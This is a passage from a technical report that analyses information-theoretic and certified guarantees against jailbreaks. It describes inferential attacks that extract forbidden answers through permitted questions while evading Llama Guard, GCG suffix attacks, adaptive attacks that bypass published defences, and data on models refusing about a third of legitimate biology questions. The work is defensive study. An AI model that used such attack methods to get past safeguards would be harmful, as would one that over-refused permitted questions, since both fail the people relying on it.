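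A weaker limit still holds if the traffic changes only moderately. If no prompt becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, p can grow by at most a factor of c. With c = 10, the limit of 3.75% becomes 37.5%, and above c = 27 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts p. This weaker limit could cover a product launch in a new country, but not an attacker who keeps sending a prompt that used to occur once in a million conversations, because c is then a million.

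### Channel capacity and its price

The obvious repair is to take the largest mutual information over all distributions of prompts, including the attacker's. This is the channel capacity C, which Shannon introduced to describe how much a noisy line can carry. It has a second definition that is more useful for a guarantee:

C = max over P(x) of I(X;R) = min over Q of max over x of D( P(r|x) ‖ Q(r) )

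On the right side of the identity, we choose one reference distribution Q over replies and find the prompt whose replies differ most from it. The best Q makes this largest difference as small as possible. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves the identity for any finite set of outputs, which covers language models because replies have a maximum length. It also interprets C geometrically as the radius of the set of reply distributions, with the best Q at the centre.

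In the toy model, the best Q is the fair coin. No prompt scores more than 1 bit against it, so the capacity is 1 bit. A sender reaches this capacity by using only the bread question and the plain phishing request, each half the time.

The identity replaces an average with a maximum, so the limit on harmful replies now holds for every prompt. If q is the probability of a harmful reply under the best Q, and p(x) is the probability for prompt x, then

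p(x) ln[p(x)/q] + (1 − p(x)) ln[(1 − p(x))/(1 − q)] ≤ C

With C = 0.1 nats and q = 0.1%, no prompt can produce a harmful reply more than 3.75% of the time. This guarantee has the right form, but it requires a low q as well as a low C, because the model that always prints the phishing email has a capacity of zero and a q of 100%.

But a capacity of 0.1 nats also makes the model nearly useless. With 1,000 equally likely questions, each with a different correct answer, replies that ignored the questions would be correct at most 0.1% of the time. The inequality applies to correct answers as well as harmful ones, so the model can answer at most 3.75% of the questions correctly.

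A model that answers 90% of them needs a capacity of at least 5.9 nats. At that capacity, the limit on harmful replies is 90% when q is 0.1% and still 48% when q is one in a million. Lowering the limit to 1% would require a q of about 10⁻²⁵⁸.

Developers can build a capacity limit into a model. The encoder described earlier, with its fixed spread and limited mean, diverges from a standard Gaussian by at most half a nat per coordinate for any prompt. If the rest of the model receives only this code, the distribution of replies generated from Gaussian noise can serve as the reference. The developers can measure q by feeding in this noise and counting harmful replies, and no attacker can influence that test. If q is 0.1%, a one-coordinate code limits the harm rate to about 13% for any prompt. With ten coordinates, the limit is about 80%. The guarantee is sound, but the one-coordinate model can't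 answer more than 13% of the 1,000 questions either.

### Capacity of the harm flag

Restricting the measurement to the flag F avoids this cost, because a model can say a great deal about bread and trains without changing F. The capacity between prompt and flag depends only on the lowest and highest harm probabilities of any prompt, since every other prompt lies between these two. If at least one prompt is always safe, and the worst prompt has harm probability a, the standard formula for such a channel is

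C = log₂( 1 + a(1 − a)^((1−a)/a) )

| Harm probability of the worst prompt | Capacity between prompt and flag, in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.055 |
| 1% | 0.0053 |

A capacity of 0.0053 bits would therefore mean that no prompt succeeds more than 1% of the time. The one-in-a-million trigger has a flag capacity of one bit, even though it barely affected the mutual information.

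But to calculate this capacity, developers have to know a, the worst-case harm rate, which is the number they want to guarantee. The capacity is another way of writing that rate and doesn't make it any easier to find. Developers would still have to find the worst prompt, among some 10⁹⁰ candidates at a length of only 20 tokens. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) warns more generally that bounding the capacity of a complex system analytically may not be feasible.

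The assumption that some prompt is always safe also matters. If every prompt has a harm probability of exactly 30%, the flag's capacity is zero. Capacity limits how far the harm rate can vary between prompts, so a developer still needs a reference point known to be safe.

### Smith's two programs and min-entropy leakage

Computer security researchers met the problem of averages earlier, when they used mutual information to measure how much a program reveals about a secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, compared two short programs. With a secret of 64 random bits, they work as follows:

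- Program A checks whether the last three bits are all zero. If so, it prints the whole secret. Otherwise it prints 1.
- Program B always prints the last nine bits.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between secret and output | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | at least 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

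A is slightly safer than B by mutual information, but A reveals everything in one run out of eight, while someone who sees B's output still has to guess 55 bits. Smith shows that Fano's inequality can greatly understate how often a guess fails, so it doesn't help much here.

Smith therefore proposed starting from the attacker's success rate. The vulnerability V of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, which is the best anyone can do with one guess. Min-entropy is log₂(1/V). After the attacker sees the output Y, the expected chance of a correct guess is

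V(X|Y) = Σ over y of max over x of P(x) P(y|x)

and the min-entropy leakage is log₂[ V(X|Y) / V(X) ]. A leakage of 9 bits means that the output makes a correct guess 2⁹ = 512 times as likely. For a program without randomness and a uniformly distributed secret, the leakage is simply the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. In that case it also equals the channel capacity, a match that Smith calls curious and possibly a coincidence.

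If all secrets are equally likely, the leakage becomes

log₂ [ Σ over y of max over x of P(y|x) ]

*Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* (Wu, Issa and colleagues, 2021) defines this quantity for any distribution of secrets and calls it maximal leakage. It doesn't depend on how often each secret occurs, as long as each one can occur. For the rare trigger, the highest probabilities of a harmful reply and a harmless reply are both 1. They sum to 2, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, however rare the trigger is.

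Maximal leakage thus gives better warning of harmful outputs than mutual information, but it shares some of capacity's gaps. It is zero for the model that always prints the phishing email and high for a model that names each request it refuses, and computing it for the harm flag again requires finding the worst prompt. Issa and colleagues also use it to derive a limit on p. If no single reply counts as harmful for more than a share α of the prompts, p is at most α · 2^L, where L is the maximal leakage in bits. For the trigger, α is one in a million and the limit is two in a million. That figure holds for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who sends only the trigger raises α to 1.

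Smith uses a third program to acknowledge that no single number can rank all threats. This program prints all but the last three bits of the secret, and its min-entropy leakage is also about 61 bits. An attacker with eight guesses would prefer it to A, because eight guesses are always enough to find the secret. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be more dangerous, because the attacker can tell from its output when it is safe to guess.

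### PAC Privacy, where the limit works

The inequality between p, q and I does support a guarantee in data privacy. Xiao and Devadas (2022) introduced this guarantee, called PAC (probably approximately correct) Privacy, in *PAC Privacy*. In their setting, someone draws a dataset X from a known distribution and publishes a result computed from it, such as an average or a trained model. The adversary knows the distribution and the procedure, has unlimited computing power, and tries to infer something about X from the result.

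Here E is the event that the adversary's guess succeeds. Without the published result, the best guess succeeds with probability q, which follows from the known distribution. Mutual information limits how far p can rise above q. In one of the paper's examples, each entry in the dataset is one of 100 equally likely values, so a blind guess is right 1% of the time. If the result carries at most 1 nat of information about the dataset, no adversary can identify a given entry more than 36% of the time. With 50 independent entries that the procedure treats alike, the limit falls to 6%, because the adversary can't learn much about all of them from a single nat.

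To keep the mutual information low, the publisher adds Gaussian noise to the result. For a single number with standard deviation σ and noise with standard deviation s, the information is at most

½ ln(1 + σ²/s²) nats

The formula needs only the spread of the result. It gives an upper bound, unlike the estimates from trained critics, because a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given spread. The publisher runs the procedure on many simulated datasets, measures the spread and sets the noise accordingly. Xiao and Devadas prove that this works with any desired confidence if the publisher runs enough simulations and knows a limit on the size of the result. That limit rules out the rare but enormous contributions that make mutual information impossible to bound from samples alone.

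The noise can be small enough to keep the result useful. Xiao and Devadas trained a small network on a random half of the MNIST digits and added enough noise to its weights to limit the information to 1 nat. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%. For the average of a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, noise of 0.28 was enough to meet the same limit, while a method that protects every possible dataset needed 17.7, or 63 times as much.

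Protection weakens with repeated releases. Xiao and Devadas prove that when the releases use independent randomness, the total information they reveal is at most the sum of the separate amounts. This upper bound can be far too high. In the earlier example of a secret bit that each reply shows correctly 60% of the time, the sum for 100 replies is 2.9 bits, although the secret holds only one. Wu and colleagues show that the true total approaches its maximum exponentially fast as releases accumulate. In this example, the gap between the total and one bit eventually halves about every 34 replies.

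Even in this setting, replies that carry little mutual information can let a guesser do far better than chance. Suppose a developer hides one of a million equally likely codes in a system prompt and ensures that the replies carry at most 1 nat about it. The inequality then limits a guesser's chance of success to 9.5%, far above one in a million. The limit can't be much lower, because a model that reveals the whole code 7.2% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing also leaks 1 nat. By contrast, a min-entropy leakage of 1 nat would limit the guesser's chance to 2.7 in a million. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) still limits mutual information but calculates it more tightly than the Gaussian formula does, so the publisher can add less noise.

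The conditions that make PAC Privacy work don't hold for jailbreaks. In PAC Privacy, the publisher decides how to draw X and the adversary can't change it, but in a jailbreak the attacker writes X. The publisher can also set q to the chance that a blind guess succeeds, a value that holds for every adversary, but there is no such baseline for a harmful reply. Xiao and Devadas state that their method doesn't apply when the process that produces the data can't be simulated, which rules out jailbreaks because nobody can simulate all future attackers.

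Xiao and Devadas also calculated how much noise is needed to limit the information for every procedure and every source of data, without assuming a known distribution. For a result with d coordinates and a length of at most r, Gaussian noise that keeps the information below a small limit v must have a size at least on the order of r√(d/v). Since v is small, this noise is much larger than the result itself, and they conclude that it generally makes the published result useless.

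## Choosing which information counts as harmful

Mutual information does not distinguish harmful information from harmless information. A reply that picks one of eight equally likely bread recipes carries 3 bits, and so does a reply that picks one of eight equally likely phishing templates. Somebody has to decide which information is harmful. In the defences described so far, that decision is made in the training data, through IBProtector's refusal targets or RepNoise's collection of harmful answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes it part of the measure itself. It starts from a list of forbidden answers and counts only what an attacker learns about those.

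### Two kinds of adversary

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two goals an attacker might have. A security adversary wants the model to give a forbidden reply. Each query has a set of forbidden replies, and the attack succeeds if the model's reply is in that set. Jailbreaks are attacks of this kind, and the certificates defined at the start of the report also concern this goal.

An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question, whether or not the model ever states it. The adversary asks permitted questions and works out the forbidden answer from the replies. A model with a perfect certificate against harmful outputs could therefore still let the adversary learn the forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that robustness to jailbreaks "provides a false sense of safety". That is a bit strong, since a certificate would still stop anyone who can't do the inference,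 but they are right that it covers only one of the two goals.

### Impermissible information leakage

To measure the second goal, they compare the attacker's belief in the correct forbidden answer before and after the conversation. If the probability goes from p₀ to p₁, the impermissible information leakage is

p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀)

Weighting the logarithm by the final belief distinguishes an attacker who almost knows the answer from one who is still nearly ignorant. The logarithm alone, which is the usual measure of how much a reply has changed a belief, is ln 9 = 2.2 nats both when the belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and when it rises from 0.001 to 0.009. With the weighting, the first change measures 1.98 nats and the second 0.02.

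When a question has several forbidden answers, the leakage is the sum over all of them. Unlike mutual information, this sum excludes permitted answers. Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked flat, and the reply convinces them that the best way is to call a locksmith. They have learned a lot, so the reply would count as a failure of the defence under a limit on mutual information. Glukhov and colleagues see no harm in an attacker becoming certain of a harmless answer.

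### Leakage in the experiments

Glukhov and colleagues ran their experiments on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions meant as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They kept the questions that the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. A small model acted as the attacker, questioning Llama-3.1-70B while Llama Guard filtered both the questions and the replies. For comparison, the researchers adapted the PAIR jailbreak to the same task. The table gives the average leakage with standard errors.

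| Subject and attacking model | Inferential attack | PAIR | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral-7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 |
| Chemistry, Mistral-7B | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

The inferential attack leaked more in every row, though the errors are large and one of the four differences could easily be chance. It also triggered the filters less often (0.34 times per attack against 1.15, for Mistral on biology). If the leakage figures are in nats, 0.95 corresponds to the attacker going from an even guess among four options to 81% confidence in the right one, and 0.43 corresponds to reaching 55%.

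However, the weighting means that an attacker whose belief in the right answer falls to zero scores 0, not a negative number. An attacker that learns nothing but becomes certain of a random option would score ln 4 = 1.39 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average leakage of 0.35 nats. Overconfidence alone could therefore produce much of the leakage in the table's lower figures. It is unlikely to explain 0.95, but a reader would also want to see the attacker's accuracy before and after.

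In the version published in 2025, Glukhov and colleagues partly supply this. They report how often an attacker that was wrong before the conversation was right afterwards, and the inferential attack again did better than PAIR. This measure also needs a baseline, because an attacker that switched to another option at random would be right a third of the time. The new tests covered 744 questions and more models. The attack kept its advantage even on a model that had gone through unlearning, which had cut the model's own accuracy on the biology questions from 82% to 44%.

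Few companies would put these answers on a forbidden list. The 2025 version mentions that domain experts didn't consider the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in this dataset without refusing. The researchers therefore generated about 4,800 harder candidates and kept only those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and several capable models agreed on, which left 50 biology questions.

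On these questions, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and an inferential attack raised it to 50.6%. For o3-mini, which refused much less, jailbreaks worked slightly better than inference. The better a model refuses, the more an attacker gains by asking indirectly. The answer key is based on agreement between models rather than expert judgment, but the results support the main claim of Glukhov and colleagues on questions that companies do want to block.

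### A limit on the expected leakage

Glukhov and colleagues then define what a defence would have to promise. Let h be everything the attacker sees in k interactions, p(a) the attacker's initial belief in answer a, and p(a|h) the belief afterwards. The expected leakage is

average over h of Σ p(a|h) ln [ p(a|h) / p(a) ], summed over forbidden answers a

A defence provides information censorship at level ε if this quantity is at most ε for every choice of k queries and every initial belief in a stated collection Φ. The guarantee covers every query, unlike mutual information measured on ordinary traffic, but it still averages over the replies.

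Checking every combination of k queries is hopeless, so they look for a limit that needs only one query at a time. Their composition theorem states that if each query leaks at most ε, then

leakage from k queries ≤ kε + dependence terms

The dependence terms measure how strongly the replies are related to each other once the answer to the forbidden question is fixed. If that answer determines the replies, or if the replies are independent given it, these terms are zero and, according to the paper, the leakage adds up across replies.

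The theorem is false, even in this favourable case. Suppose a question has one forbidden answer, which the attacker considers 10% likely, and two permitted answers at 45% each. One query rules out the first permitted answer if it is wrong, and a second query does the same for the other. If the forbidden answer is correct, either reply alone raises the attacker's belief in it from 10% to 18%, and both together raise it to 100%.

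| | Expected leakage, in nats |
|---|---|
| First query alone | 0.06 |
| Second query alone | 0.06 |
| Limit according to the theorem | 0.12 |
| Both queries together | 0.23 |

The right answer determines both replies, so the dependence terms are zero and the limit should hold. But if the attacker's starting probability is 1 in 1,000 instead of 10%, the true leakage is five times the limit. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which sums over all answers although the leakage covers only the forbidden ones. The conference version has the same step. Plain mutual information adds up as the theorem requires because it also counts what each reply reveals about the permitted answers. The new definition was designed to leave that information out, and doing so breaks the composition.

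The theorem also fixes the k queries in advance. In the paper's experiments, however, the attacker asked questions in two rounds and chose the second round after reading the replies to the first.

### Randomised response

For a concrete defence, Glukhov and colleagues borrow a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. With probability t the user gets the model's real reply, and otherwise a safe string such as an empty message. The coin toss has nothing to do with the answer, so an empty message reveals nothing, and the expected leakage of one query shrinks to t times what it was. To meet a limit of ε per query, the developer sets

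t = ε ÷ (largest expected leakage of any single query)

or t = 1 if that fraction is above 1.

Suppose the most revealing query leaks 2 nats, slightly less than it takes to identify one of eight equally likely answers. With a limit of 0.02 nats per query, t is 0.02 ÷ 2 = 1%, so the model answers one query in a hundred. An attacker who sends the same query 100 times has a 63% chance of receiving the full reply. To keep the total leak over those 100 queries to 0.02 nats, the model would have to answer only about one query in 10,000.

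The broken theorem matters less for this mechanism than it seems, because a developer can choose t more cautiously. With n forbidden answers (three or more), no set of replies can leak more than ln n nats, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. If the developer sets t = ε ÷ ln n, the chance that at least one of k replies gets through is at most kt, so the expected leakage is at most kt · ln n = kε. This guarantee is valid even against attackers who choose their queries as they go, but it holds mainly because the model hardly ever replies.

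### Who writes the list of forbidden answers

The number n depends on what counts as a separate answer. In a multiple-choice test, n is four. In the general definition, the forbidden answers to a request for malware are all the strings that contain working malware. If any text of 100 tokens could be a forbidden answer, ln n is about 1,037 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000, and the model may answer one query in 52,000. Grouping texts with the same content would reduce n, but this requires a definition of "the same content". Kaneko and Baldwin faced this problem when they tested whether attackers could recover articles that a model had been trained to forget. They counted an attack as successful if its word-overlap score was at least 0.80, so an attacker who recovered every fact in different words could fail the test.

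A list can also be too short, because a model may still infer an unlearned fact from related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps these relations and looks for the minimum-cost set of additional facts to remove so that the model can't infer the target fact by any verified route. The list therefore has to include more than the target, and its contents depend on what the particular model knows.

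Some harmful knowledge can't be captured in a list of answers. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open model on a protected model's replies, each harmless by itself, could close about 40% of the gap in harmful chemistry skills between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Training on related but more distant subjects, such as general science, closed much less of the gap. The open model gained a general skill, which a limit on leakage about particular questions doesn't obviously restrict.

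Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asks and why. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, builds on what it calls dual-use concepts, such as computer networks, which are harmless but can serve harmful purposes. For these, no fixed set of forbidden answers is right for every user. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by a team at Amazon, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It instead tests whether a model makes non-experts' attack plans significantly better than public tools alone would. By this standard, a reply can contain frightening text and add nothing. Glukhov and colleagues also measure a gain over a baseline, but their baseline is what a small model knows without a search engine.

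### What the attacker already believes

The guarantee depends heavily on Φ, the collection of initial beliefs. Suppose an attacker assigns the one forbidden answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the model then states it outright. The leakage in that conversation is ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. But the proofs average leakage over all the answers the attacker considers possible, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 the model would have given a permitted one. The expected leakage is therefore 0.0069 nats, so a model that hides nothing still meets the limit of 0.02 nats.

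With a single forbidden answer, the expected leakage of a full disclosure peaks at 0.37 nats, when the attacker initially gives that answer a 37% probability. Randomised response may answer only about 5% of queries if Φ includes that belief, but all of them if Φ contains only an attacker who starts at 1 in 1,000. The protection is therefore weaker against attackers who know less, even though the defence is supposed to keep novices from learning dangerous things. A measured leakage of 0.95, from questions where the forbidden answer was always the true one, is also not comparable with a guaranteed ε.

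The assumption is more reasonable when the secret is a specific fact about a person or a document. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies an adversary who uses a model's harmless replies to infer secrets in the text the model was given. The adversary knows the model and the distribution of possible texts, so the adversary's initial beliefs follow from the set-up. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) uses differential privacy to limit an attacker's advantage in guessing a sensitive attribute. Differential privacy adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the output. Some advantage remains even with perfect privacy. If job titles predict salaries, an attacker who knows someone's title can guess their salary without the model.

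### Finding the most revealing query

To set t by the original formula, a developer has to know the largest leakage of any query, which requires the same search over all prompts that made channel capacity impractical. If the search misses the worst query, the resulting limit doesn't hold. For example, if the true maximum is 2 nats and the developer finds only 0.2, t is set to 10% instead of 1%, and the worst query leaks ten times the permitted amount.

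Measuring how much even one reply leaks is difficult outside multiple-choice tests. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested whether language models from three families could judge what information remains in an answer after a safeguard has edited it. Mahato set the pass criteria in advance, including that a judge should notice when an edit adds or removes content and should give stable scores. After 7,200 judgments, none of the judges had passed.

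There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that a filter outside the model can do this job in general. Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is intractable in one natural setting. These results rule out a general method, but they concern particular models constructed or assumed in the paper, so a good filter for a given model may still exist.

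Limits over k queries also raise a practical problem, because the company has to know which queries come from the same person. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious prompts and judges them together. For one model, the score for separating harmful users from harmless ones rose from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For another it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, and attackers who adapted to the monitor could still cause many more false alarms.

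### The cost to ordinary users

If an empty message is worth nothing to the user, randomised response keeps exactly the fraction t of the model's usefulness. In the example above, it loses 99% of the value, on questions about bread as well as on dangerous ones. The same proof would work if t varied by query, so that harmless queries always got an answer, but then the developer would have to know how much each query leaks.

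A second theorem applies to every defence that meets the limit, however it works. Let U be what an ordinary user wants to know and A the answer to a malicious question. The information that the user gets from a reply is at most

ε + H(U|A) + information about permitted answers to the malicious question

and this holds for each malicious question on the list, so the smallest value counts. The middle term is the uncertainty about U that would remain for someone who knew A.

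A nurse and a poisoner might both want to know which dose of a drug is dangerous. If there are eight equally likely values and the developer has forbidden all of them, then U and A are identical, the last two terms are zero, and the nurse gets at most 0.02 of the 2.08 nats in a full answer. For a baker, the poisoner's answer is irrelevant, so the middle term is as large as all the information in the baker's answer, and the bound doesn't limit what the baker can learn. Glukhov and colleagues write that proper defences will inevitably sacrifice usefulness. Their theorem supports this for users whose questions overlap with malicious ones, but gives little support for it in other cases.

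The overlap is not small in practice. On a benchmark of legitimate biology questions, Mahato found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. These refusals come without any proved limit on leakage, so users lose answers to some legitimate questions without getting the guarantee.

The company could also serve the nurse by giving different people different access. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to answer hazardous questions only when its reply begins with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The company's software writes the marker, and the model still refuses if a user pastes it into a prompt. Because the knowledge stays in the model, the paper recommends preventing callers from sending the marker and combining the method with other safeguards. A verified nurse could then get the full 2.08 nats, but so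 could anyone who obtains the nurse's login.

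## Building a guarantee that holds for every prompt

A guarantee for every prompt has to come from a system's design, because a test covers only the attacks somebody tried. Researchers have developed several such certificates. None relies on low mutual information, although one implies a limit on it.

### What a test can support

Suppose testers draw 300 attacks at random from a fixed collection and get no harmful reply. If the true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability is 5% at p = 1%, so the testers can state with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%. (The two-sided formula that Nazeri and colleagues use gives 1.2%, because it reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit.)

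The attempts have to be independent. If an attack program rewrites its prompt after each refusal, a run of 300 prompts counts as one attempt.

The limit applies only to the collection of attacks in the test. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. *Lumos* (2025) calculates limits for each prompt from 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks. For the small open model Qwen3-4B, the limits on the share of safe replies were 79% and 100% for the best prompts. For three of the ten prompts, the upper limit was 21%, so the model fails on them most of the time. A small test can therefore easily identify a weak model, but it can't confirm that a strong one is safe.

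Nazeri and colleagues also developed a method that finds harmful replies to a prompt and adds up their exact probabilities. The sum is a lower limit on the true probability of harm, with no sampling error. It can disprove a developer's claim that this probability is below some level, but it can't prove the claim because the method may have missed other harmful replies.

Published test results for defences have often been unreliable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

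A defence can also survive an adaptive attack without being robust, especially if it is randomised. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* reports an attack that left four deterministic defences with almost no robustness, while three randomised ones still refused 62% to 88% of the prompts. The paper doesn't count this as real robustness, because random changes to the prompt make it hard for a search program to identify which edits help. An attack's success also depends on what it targets. With the same budget, the attack succeeded 88% of the time when optimised against the model and its filter together, and 8% when optimised against the model alone.

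### Erasing tokens and checking again

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* gives a certificate for attacks that add text to a harmful request. In the simplest case, the attacker appends up to d tokens, and the procedure, called erase-and-check, works as follows:

1. A safety filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The program erases the last token and runs the filter again, and continues until it has erased d tokens.
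3. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker appended at most d tokens, one of the versions is the original request. A filter that flags the original request will therefore flag that version, whatever the suffix contains. The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on harmful requests without a suffix, so measuring it requires no attacks. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task.

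The main risk is false alarms, because a safe prompt has to pass every check. With d = 20, there are 21 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the procedure would reject 19% of safe prompts. In the tests, it rejected only 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened safe prompts.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 100-token prompt and d = 20:

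| Where the attacker can add tokens | Checks per prompt |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Anywhere, one at a time | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

The paper also describes faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these have no certificate. Even the full procedure gives no guarantee for a 21-token suffix, or for the 8% of harmful requests that the Llama 2 filter misses without any attack.

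### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, observed that adversarial suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for such suffixes, to below 1%. Their defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and generates a reply to each. A judge labels the replies, and the user receives one whose label matches the majority.

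The certificate assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. If α is the probability that the random changes disable the attack in one copy, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N,t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With α = 80% and ten copies, this is 99.4%. The formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also requires k to be at most the number of characters the defence changes.

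Nobody can know k for an attack that doesn't exist yet. If α is below one half, voting helps the attacker. At α = 40%, the defence succeeds 37% of the time with ten copies but only 3% with a hundred. A jailbreak that relies on its meaning, such as a role-play story, could well still work with a few typos, and so have a low α.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that the instability assumption rarely holds in practice. As more characters change, the success rates of GCG and PAIR decay exponentially instead of dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore allows an attack to survive k or more changes with probability up to ε. With ε = 20%, α in the example above falls to 64%, and the guarantee falls from 99.4% to 89%. This guarantee is more realistic, but ε comes from known attacks, so it covers new attacks only if they are about as fragile as those. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense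 via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defences in general and adds a second stage, called rectifying, to balance harmlessness and helpfulness.

SmoothLLM's certificate also assumes that the judge labels every reply correctly. A developer with such a judge could block all attacks without the vote, by withholding every reply the judge flags. If the judge makes mistakes, the certificate covers only what the judge labels harmful. Using ten copies of each prompt also requires generating ten replies. Xu and colleagues describe the trade-off between strong defences and efficient service as unresolved.

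We can drop the instability assumption if we certify a harmfulness detector instead of the reply. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* does this with several kinds of random change. In the simplest, the program blanks out each token with probability β, asks the detector whether the prompt is harmful, and averages the answers over many draws. If an attacker changes d tokens, the program blanks out all of them with probability β^d, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. An average score of p on the original prompt can therefore fall to no less than

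p − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.9 and p = 1, the score is at least 0.81 after two tokens are changed and at least 0.48 after seven. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 therefore withstands up to six changes, but it has to recognise harmful requests with nine out of ten tokens missing.

In the paper's tests, which replaced tokens at random instead of blanking them, the certificate for a GPT-4o detector covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For a Llama-3-8B detector, it covered 6.41 when changes were limited to a suffix. GCG's suffixes typically have 20 tokens.

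### Comparing each reply with a guide model

Emde and colleagues don't need to describe the attacks at all. They train a small guide model G only on text about the permitted subject, such as medicine, and never show it the user's prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, has four steps:

1. The main model L writes a reply y with N tokens to the prompt x.
2. The program calculates the reply's probability under both models, L(y|x) and G(y).
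3. It returns the reply if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] is at most bN, where b is a limit in bits per token.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

For every prompt x and every reply y, this gives

Pr(VALID returns y) ≤ 2^(bN) · T · G(y)

The proof has two cases. If L(y|x) is more than 2^(bN) · G(y), the program never returns y. Otherwise, the model generates y with probability at most 2^(bN) · G(y) on each attempt, and T attempts raise this by at most a factor of T. An attacker's prompt can change L(y|x) but not the bound, because G doesn't depend on the prompt.

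In the medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters and allowed one attempt. To keep every forbidden reply in the test set below a probability of 10⁻⁵, VALID had to reject 15% of good medical answers. The score on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at this limit and to 47.7% at a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. A deployer who needs 10⁻⁹ would therefore lose between 7 and 26 percentage points, probably closer to 26.

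The forbidden replies in this test were answers to questions on non-medical subjects, such as geography. They stand in for all the replies a medical chatbot shouldn't give, which nobody could list in full.

### From one reply to all harmful replies

VALID limits the probability of each forbidden reply, but a deployer wants to limit the probability of getting any of them. This is possible if the program applies one limit to the whole reply, whatever its length. Let Q be a fixed reference model that doesn't see the prompt, and suppose that every reply r satisfies

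P(r|x) ≤ e^k · Q(r)

Adding this up over the set H of all harmful replies gives

Pr(harmful reply to x) ≤ e^k · Q(H)

With k = 7, e^k is about 1,097. If the reference model produces a harmful reply once in a billion samples, no prompt can raise the probability above about one in a million. The limit also holds for adaptive attackers, because it applies to every prompt they choose. Over 1,000 attempts, their chance of succeeding at least once is at most 0.11%.

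Long replies make a small k hard to achieve. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the main model gives each token of a good answer a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives it 0.05. The ratio between their probabilities for the whole answer doubles with every token and passes 1,097, the limit for k = 7, at the eleventh. A program with that k would therefore reject any good answer longer than ten tokens. For an off-topic reply, to which the guide gives 0.01 per token, the ratio passes the limit at the fourth token.

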